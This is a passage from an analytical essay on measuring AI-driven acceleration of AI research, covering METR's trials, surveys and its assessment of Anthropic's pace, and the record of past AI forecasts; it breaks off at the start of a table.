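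The claim that a large gap exists is much better supported. GPT-6 Astra's reported benchmark horizon at the 50% level is about 40 hours, 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's rates. The forum post *Where's my ten minute AGI?* had already argued that benchmark horizons overstate practical usefulness, partly because METR's tasks are so self-contained. Using a benchmark horizon to estimate what AI can do unsupervised inside an AI company will probably overstate the length of the tasks by a factor of ten or more, at least when length is measured by the time a company insider would need.

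### What controlled trials measured

Randomised trials deal with the selection problem by randomly assigning when people can use AI. In a METR trial, Becker and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced developers to list tasks in open-source projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or barred AI for each of the 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

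The models of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown doesn't show how current tools affect productivity. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers perceived and what the trial measured is still relevant, because much of the evidence on productivity is self-reported.

METR ran a second trial in late 2025, but trials like these become harder to run as AI improves. The extra effort of working without AI grows, which makes the trials more expensive. Developers also pick the tasks knowing that they may have to do them without AI, so they may leave out work that is only worth doing with it, which could hide some of AI's largest benefits.

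A single trial measures the effect of AI tools at one point in time. To support a claim about pace, researchers would have to repeat the trial with similar people and the same kinds of task, and few have done so.

### What workers report

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them about three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

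Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher does 100 hours of important work in a month. With AI, the same work takes 90 hours, and the researcher spends the other ten building ten dashboards that would each have taken ten hours by hand. The month's output would have taken 200 hours without AI, so the researcher is twice as fast. But if nobody needs the dashboards, the work is worth hardly more than before.

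The respondents may not be typical. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to take part. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

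Developers in the 2025 trial thought tasks had taken 0.8 times as long with AI, but the tasks had actually taken 1.19 times as long, so they underestimated the time by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated their gains by the same factor, their reported threefold gain in speed would really be twofold, and the gain in value would be between zero and about a third. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, or whether it applies to value as well as time.

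The survey's respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. If people always overestimated by the same factor, the ratio between the 2025 and 2026 figures would still be correct. But they gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, when they already felt that the tools had become much better. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would give a trend that doesn't rely on memory and show whether the 2027 forecast was accurate.

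### Comparing what a dollar buys

METR's expenditure horizon compares what people and AI agents achieve with the same money. It is the budget at which both are expected to achieve the same improvement. Agents are expected to achieve more than people on smaller budgets, and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* describes the first results.

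METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that people need roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. That work costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

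The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and their own operating costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but that most of them amounted to adjusting settings.

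METR estimates that $3,300 of human work produces a gain of about 1.3%. The horizon depends directly on this price for human work, which METR considers very uncertain. If people actually needed $5,000 for each 1% gain, the horizon of an agent whose gains had stopped at 1.3% would double to about $6,600 with no improvement in its performance.

Repeating the test with later models from the same starting point could give good evidence about pace. The test gives credit for partial success and counts the cost of experiments, which time horizons leave out. The agents tested so far don't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so the low figures may already be out of date. But as the contest continues, volunteers will publish better solutions that later models may learn in training, so METR will have to check that higher scores don't come from memorized solutions. The test also measures agents working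 alone, while most researchers work with them.

### Why adoption and capability can diverge

The computer scientist Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI isn't the same as automating them, and that automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process. As a precedent, he cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. By his account, these teams ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify as a task, and thinks they will limit how fast everything else can go.

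Work that AI doesn't speed up can hide rapid improvement in the models. Suppose AI does half of a project's work ten times as fast as people, and the other half takes as long as before. The project then takes 55% of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster still, the project takes 50.5% of the original time, which is only about 9% faster than before the improvement. Someone who measured capability by finished projects would see little progress.

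Google's data show that AI use can be much more widespread than full automation. AI writes more than 75% of the code that Google DeepMind puts into use, according to another iXBT report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). But staff delegated only 11.9% of proposed code changes completely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. If all changes took equal effort and the delegated ones took no human time, that would save people about 12% of the work.

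*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on that model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. An internal index of Gemini's capabilities, based on 92 tests, had grown by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase was not statistically significant, but the pace may still have changed, since a few months of noisy data could easily obscure a real speed-up of that size.

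By the end of November, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting the recent leap in the company's models to AI that helps improve AI (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released several models by then, so the situation may have changed since the October report. But Kavukcuoglu made the claim in a newspaper interview, and it needs figures like those in the October report to count as a measurement.

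Use of a model can also fall sharply while its capability stays the same. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of the work to other models. A chart of Astra's use would show a sharp drop in August, although the model had not become less capable.

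Rapid adoption is equally weak evidence of rapid progress. The typical OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose from about $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The success rates don't suggest that the agents became four times as capable in those two months. Researchers may have learned to run more agents at once, or found the tools worth using for more of their work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that people have to correct, and spending figures don't distinguish that work from correct work.

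Field data work best for claims about a particular workplace, such as "OpenAI's agents completed about twice the share of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October as in March." To support a claim about capability, a company could save a random sample of real requests from March, with the files as they stood at the time, and run them again on each new model. The tasks would be as messy as real work, and because they stayed the same, changes in what people chose to delegate could not affect the trend. To support a claim about the pace of research, the company would also need to show that the same amount of staff and computing power was producing finished results sooner.

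## A worked case: whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR staff judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Newspapers made a broader claim that month, reporting that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. METR staff also thought that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and development (R&D) probably explained most of the speed-up. The rate could have doubled even if they are wrong about the cause.

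### What METR had access to

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, measures of how efficient its training methods had become, headcounts, staff surveys and counts of code. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records for their scores. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary at length on his blog, thezvi.

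Those scores were probably the most useful thing METR saw. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of the models, identified only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders who track progress by public launches could not have included these models.

METR recorded the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so even an unreleased model can be placed on the timeline. Mixing these dates with launch dates would create a false acceleration. Suppose a company uses each model internally for two months before launch, and two models launch a year apart. Someone who dates the older model by its launch and the newer one by its internal release will place them ten months apart instead of twelve, and so overstate the pace of progress by 20%.

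### From 1.9 to "about twice"

METR measured progress on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. After October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range for its overall judgement and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It based that judgement partly on evidence other than benchmarks, and some of its staff disagreed with it.

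As Brinsa explains, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate is this sensitive because Anthropic's recent models cover a higher part of the index than its earlier ones. If a point on the higher part represents 58% as much improvement as a point lower down, an apparent ratio of 1.9 is really 1.1. If it represents 150% as much, the ratio is about 2.9.

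METR also expressed the result in years. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. This comparison depends on the unit as much as the 1.9 does, because it treats a gain low on the scale as equal to one higher up. A time lag between two developers does not depend on the unit in this way.

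There was also some doubt about whether the rate had changed at all. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The unreleased models stayed on the steeper line, which makes a lasting change more plausible than a one-off gain. But they cover only a few months and come from one company, so they may share whatever made the first of them unusually good.

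### A slow start or a fast finish

The ratio may also be high because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which METR listed among the reasons it might be overstating the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. If the baseline accounts for the whole difference between 1.9 and 1.4, Anthropic used to improve about a quarter more slowly than developers as a group.

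A company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have found, and its pace should drop once it has caught up. This could explain part of the rise in late 2025. It is a weaker explanation for the models Anthropic trained between July and October 2026, because Claude Fable 5 was already level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index by September.

The lower figure, 1.4, may be too low for the industry. METR had this access only at Anthropic, so the other developers' models in the comparison had presumably been released, and those developers may also have had stronger models in internal use. The speed-up on Google DeepMind's internal index was similar, at 1.3 times, but it was not statistically significant.

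METR's baseline period also includes an earlier speedup. Epoch AI had found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, partway through that period. Suppose a developer improved by 1 unit a month in the first half of the baseline period and 2 units a month ever since. Its average for the period would be 1.5 units a month, so the following year would look 1.33 times as fast even though the pace hadn't changed since the middle of the baseline period.

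### Splitting progress into causes

Researchers usually divide progress in AI between training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, so it improves with better training methods and better data. If a developer doubles its training compute and also halves the compute needed for a given result, the effect is about the same as using four times the compute with the old methods. On an index that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute,

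rate of progress = k × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where both growth rates are logarithmic and *k* is the number of points gained per unit of growth.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may have grown enormously, and it may account for much of the progress. But if it grew no faster than before, the second term has to explain the whole speed-up, so that term must have risen by more than 1.9 times. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because the other inputs to research would have to grow remarkably fast.

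How much faster the second term grew depends on its earlier share of progress, and public estimates of that share are poor. Ho and colleagues' figures put the share at about half for frontier models, but their range for the yearly gain in efficiency included no gain at all. METR saw Anthropic's own efficiency figures, which should be much better, but the public can't use them.

METR then guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace. AI assistance would account for 0.72 of that and everything else for 0.18, so without AI assistance, Anthropic would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the figure without AI assistance is 1.06, and if it is 3, the figure is 1.4.

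The table carries this through for three possible shares. Its last column assumes that AI affects only algorithmic efficiency.

| Share of earlier progress from training compute | Speed-up needed in algorithmic efficiency | Part of that speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.4 times | 1.9 times |
| One half | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Two thirds | 3.7 times | 2.4 times |

In the middle row, without AI, algorithmic efficiency would have improved 1.36 times as fast as before. AI multiplied that by about 2.1, to 2.8 times the earlier rate. So METR's two estimates together imply that AI roughly doubled the rate at which Anthropic improves its methods.

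The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR attached a lot of uncertainty to it. There was no Anthropic without AI assistance to compare against that year. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought the biggest factor was probably hiring.

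Another possible explanation is the temporary boost from scaling up reinforcement learning that *METR Time Horizons* described. METR had figures on training compute in several areas, so it could check this better than an outsider.

### The compute that runs experiments

METR's finding about training compute leaves out R&D compute, the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this omission greatly inflates AI's share. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, a sensible company will buy or set aside more compute to test them.

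Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If labour and R&D compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44%, less than half, to AI labour and 36% to R&D compute.

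The argument is based on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, so testing it requires a figure for how much R&D compute actually grew. If chips were scarce and compute grew less than Anthropic had an incentive to expand it, AI's share would be larger. METR knew of no shortage of compute for experiments that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, which suggests that Anthropic could expand that compute, but METR's understanding of such limits changed several times during the assessment.

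Percentages are also a poor way to describe causes that multiply each other. In the example where both inputs double, taking away the extra labour reduces progress from 2 to 1.37, so labour seems responsible for 63% of the gain. If we instead take away the extra compute, progress falls to 1.46, so compute seems responsible for 54%. The two shares add up to 117% because about a sixth of the gain appears only when both inputs grow, and both shares include it.

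METR and Tadepalli may therefore disagree less than it appears from their percentages. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers so productive, it would have had neither the extra compute nor the productivity gain without AI, and it is correct to attribute a large share to AI. How to slow the company down is a different question. Tadepalli concludes that his account favours regulations that restrict R&D compute, and that conclusion would follow even if AI had prompted the purchases.

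### Twelvefold productivity and eightfold code

The formula also helps judge claims about how productive Anthropic's staff have become. METR's estimates imply that AI roughly doubled the pace of improvement in methods. If R&D compute had stayed the same, AI would have had to make research labour 3.7 times as productive to do this. If R&D compute had grown in proportion, about 2.1 times would have been enough.

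In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Under the formula, a true twelvefold gain would make Anthropic's overall pace about 3.2 times as fast even with no extra R&D compute, slightly above the top of METR's range. The employees probably overestimated, as developers did in METR's earlier trial, but a large gain in someone's daily work is compatible with a much smaller one for the company.

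It matters what employees mean by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict definition. AI makes technical staff four times as productive if Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely and have those staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level. Yet 3.7 is close to 4, so METR's estimates require either that later models had brought Anthropic near that level by October or that R&D compute had grown a good deal. This indirectly supports Tadepalli.

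The amount of code Anthropic produces is easier to measure than its productivity but harder to interpret. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

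The conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. If research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. But if half of that code is padding, the useful amount has grown only fourfold, and output has grown by a factor of about 1.6. Language models can easily write long code, so line counts are a worse measure of useful work now than when people typed the code.

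Anthropic also reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its R&D work, up from almost nothing at the start of the year, and collaborates on about 90%. Ghaffary adds in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were working at the company at any one time in August. These figures describe who does the work, and they would be the same even if Claude took as long as the people it replaced.

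METR has doubted Anthropic's surveys before. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as negative. That survey was used to support a claim that AI could not yet automate R&D, so both sides of the argument have relied on weak self-reports.

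### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and agreed that the company could redact any non-public information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it, and some did. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to fit it together.

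Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its policy on scaling up AI safely, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

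The safety argument is partly persuasive, because a training method that speeds up one company would probably speed up its competitors. The argument is weaker for totals, such as how much R&D compute grew in a year. A rival would learn little about how to train a model from that figure, but publishing it would do much to settle the dispute over Tadepalli's argument. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. This time METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

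The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show why access matters. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI but said it had not yet reached a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. KSL reported that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration overall. "Not yet 2" and "1.97" are both accurate, but someone who read only the public version could easily imagine a much lower factor, such as 1.3.

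Doubling matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, uses it as a threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to R&D, if automation by AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

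METR's figure can't settle that, partly because the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR compared the past year with an earlier period that may have been slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 25% higher than the average over METR's baseline period, METR's acceleration of 1.9 would be only about 1.5 by the policy's measure. The range from 1.3 to 3 also includes the threshold whichever baseline Anthropic uses. However, the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, which makes Cotra's reading easier to defend.

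McCandlish also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace "in the coming weeks". The analysis would be most useful if it included a table of every model's index score and the date the model became available to employees, along with the yearly growth of training compute and R&D compute. Outsiders could then repeat METR's calculation under their own assumptions.

### Whether the speed-up will compound

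METR saw a significant risk that further progress could bring even faster acceleration. Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to AI far beyond human ability within a year.

Greenblatt's formula gives some idea of how strong the feedback would have to be. In the middle row of the table, training compute contributes 0.5 to the current pace of 1.9 and improved methods contribute 1.4. If better models doubled the productivity of research labour again while R&D compute stayed the same, methods would improve 1.46 times as fast and the overall pace would rise to 2.55, an increase of about a third. If R&D compute doubled as well, the pace would rise to 3.3, an increase of about three quarters. The overall pace doesn't double in either case, and the calculation ignores the possibility that good ideas get harder to find.

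So a compounding acceleration needs either each round of improvement to raise research productivity by more than the last, or a large and continuing supply of compute. METR's researchers heard that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic staff described signs that this could soon change. If it does, labour could grow far faster than in the formula's examples, and an estimate based on AI as an assistant would no longer apply.

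### Which parts of the claim hold up

Anthropic's models likely improved faster on tasks with checkable answers in the year to October 2026 than in the previous year and a half. METR's estimates of the speedup were all above 1, although the lowest, 1.1, would hardly be noticeable. A doubling is a reasonable central estimate for Anthropic, but the evidence does not support applying it to the whole industry or to work that is hard to grade.

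The evidence for the cause is weaker. Outsiders have to trust METR that training compute did not grow faster, though METR had the data and no obvious reason to get this wrong. If METR is right, the speed-up is hard to explain unless AI assistance played a large part, and the interviews, code and timing are all consistent with this. But the 80% figure is a guess about a quantity whose definition is disputed, so it isn't reliable enough to use as a measurement in a forecast.

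People without special access will be able to test this using Anthropic's next releases. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. If that was also Anthropic's old rate, its best model should gain about 7 points in six months at the old pace and about 13 at the new one. Epoch's interval for each model is about six points wide, which should be just narrow enough to tell the two paces apart.

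## Learning from the record of past forecasts

Since 2021, forecasters have published many predictions about AI that name a test, a date and a score or probability, and enough of those dates have passed to assess the predictions' accuracy. Some forecasters extended a trend, while others estimated how much computing power an ability would need, pooled many people's judgments or combined several measures. Most of the predictions with known outcomes were about benchmarks one to four years ahead. Most forecasts about human-level AI are for dates still in the future.

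### Trend lines against people

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions with known answers. Individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend formula.

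The formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. Their success therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have correctly answered the AI questions. In AI, trend lines have often been too low. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and past growth implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, Cotra considered her own forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. By the autumn, press reports put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about twice what the trend had implied for December.

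### Starting from compute

A forecaster with no scores to extrapolate can start from inputs such as compute. In 2020, Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She based the estimate on "biological anchors", which were comparisons with the human brain, a person's lifetime of experience, and evolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Her median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

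In this calculation, the supply of compute is easier to estimate than the requirement. Suppose the compute available to developers, adjusted for better algorithms, grows fourfold a year. An error of a factor of ten in the estimated requirement then moves the forecast date by 1.7 years, and an error of a factor of a million moves it by ten years. With twofold growth, the same errors move it by 3.3 and 20 years. Estimates of the requirement based on comparisons with biology can easily differ by a factor of a million.

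Nobody can check these dates against outcomes yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field's methods for the research organisation RAND, using language models to write most of the first draft. They count compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value, because hardware economics and investment drive those trends. But they found that the influential models built on them had not been independently validated.

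### A contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks. For 30 June 2022, the forecasters predicted 57.1% on MMLU and 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model had scored 6.9% when the forecasts were commissioned. The results were 67.5% and 50.3%, both outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. The forecasters did better on the other two benchmarks. The best score was 75.3% on video recognition, against a forecast of 73.0%, and 66.6% on a test of resistance to deliberately altered images, against a forecast of 70.4%.

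The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. No central estimate could have been close to both scores, but a wider range could have covered both. Few people had yet tried to do well on MATH, so forecasters should have given a large jump more than a tiny probability.

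Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares several groups' forecasts for the following June. Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU. Their median forecast a year ahead was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had pointed out publicly that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%, and GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did much better, and so did Steinhardt. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU.

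Steinhardt had also written down which improvements he expected and roughly how many points each would add. That let him check whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text.

One participant skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. Forecasters of published scores are therefore partly guessing what companies have already built and when they will announce it.

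### The mathematics olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument in 2021 led them to make testable forecasts. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their probabilities that an AI built before the contest could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. On a similar question in the XPT, superforecasters gave 2.3% and specialists 8.6%.

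In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano later confirmed that the question had resolved as yes.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

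| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Score if there had been no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| XPT specialists | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |

These scores are much worse than typical averages over many questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters average 0.081 and the best AI model tested, GPT-4.5, averages 0.101. But a forecaster who gives events an 8% chance should expect about one in twelve of them to happen. Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky had each given ten unrelated events the same probability he gave this one. If one of the ten happened, Christiano would score slightly better, averaging 0.090 to Yudkowsky's 0.094. If two happened, Yudkowsky would score better, averaging 0.162 to Christiano's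 0.174.

Christiano had worked out beforehand how much the result should count. Yudkowsky's probability of a gold medal was twice his, so Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if it happened, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if it didn't. Christiano had also warned that the question tested little beyond his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

The medal was also a noisy measure of ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. A commenter on Christiano's post, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, had warned that with a set of problems like the one in 2015, a specialised program might solve five and still be nowhere near solving the last. Christiano had separately estimated a 4% chance that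 an AI would solve the hardest problem, and had said he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without solving it.

### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

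The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but a reader of the post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the 2026 forecast amounts to about two. A score of five out of 15 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The forecasts are also judged against the best score reached, so one lucky result settles the question even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

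The panel also forecast what METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. In November, Naam put the same model's time horizon at 4 hours, which would be above all three medians. The two figures may come from different editions of METR's estimates, so the accuracy of the forecasts could depend on which edition is used to judge them.

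The experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Their forecast for the end of 2026 implies that the 80% horizon would double about every seven months until then, but their 2030 date for an eight-hour horizon implies a doubling time of about three years from 2027 onward. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the medians come from separate questions and a date can allow for the chance that progress stalls. If Naam's conversion from the ECI is right, one recent model already has a horizon of about nine hours, so AI passed the experts' 2030 milestone within months of the survey.

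Pooling forecasts can't fix an ambiguous question. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap is time for employers to adopt the technology, but rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

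We also can't use a good short-term record to identify whom to trust about distant dates. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, is the best-known forecast to have predicted faster progress than occurred. Its authors later judged that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised that estimate to 75%. If the ratio stayed the same, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would come in May 2028 at 65% of the pace or in December 2027 at 75%. But the scenario's progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so the ratio for the early, slower part is weak evidence about the rest.

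The scenario was one of several paths its authors considered. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave AI a substantial chance of surpassing human coders by the end of 2027. Lifland lowered that chance a month later. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, began 2026 with a median forecast of late 2029 for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By spring he had moved his median to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

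Other forecasters also pushed their dates back in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to about 15%. Median dates for general AI on Metaculus have also moved later at times, though Sarma and colleagues describe a much larger long-run shift toward earlier dates, from about 50 years away to about five.

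Moving a predicted date later shows only that the forecaster has changed their mind. The event may still happen on the original date, so these revisions shouldn't count as misses the way the MATH forecast does.

### Whether the errors follow a pattern

People often say that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and expect AI's wider effects too early. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 that can be used to test both claims. Most of the survey's 421 respondents followed AI closely, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

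| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
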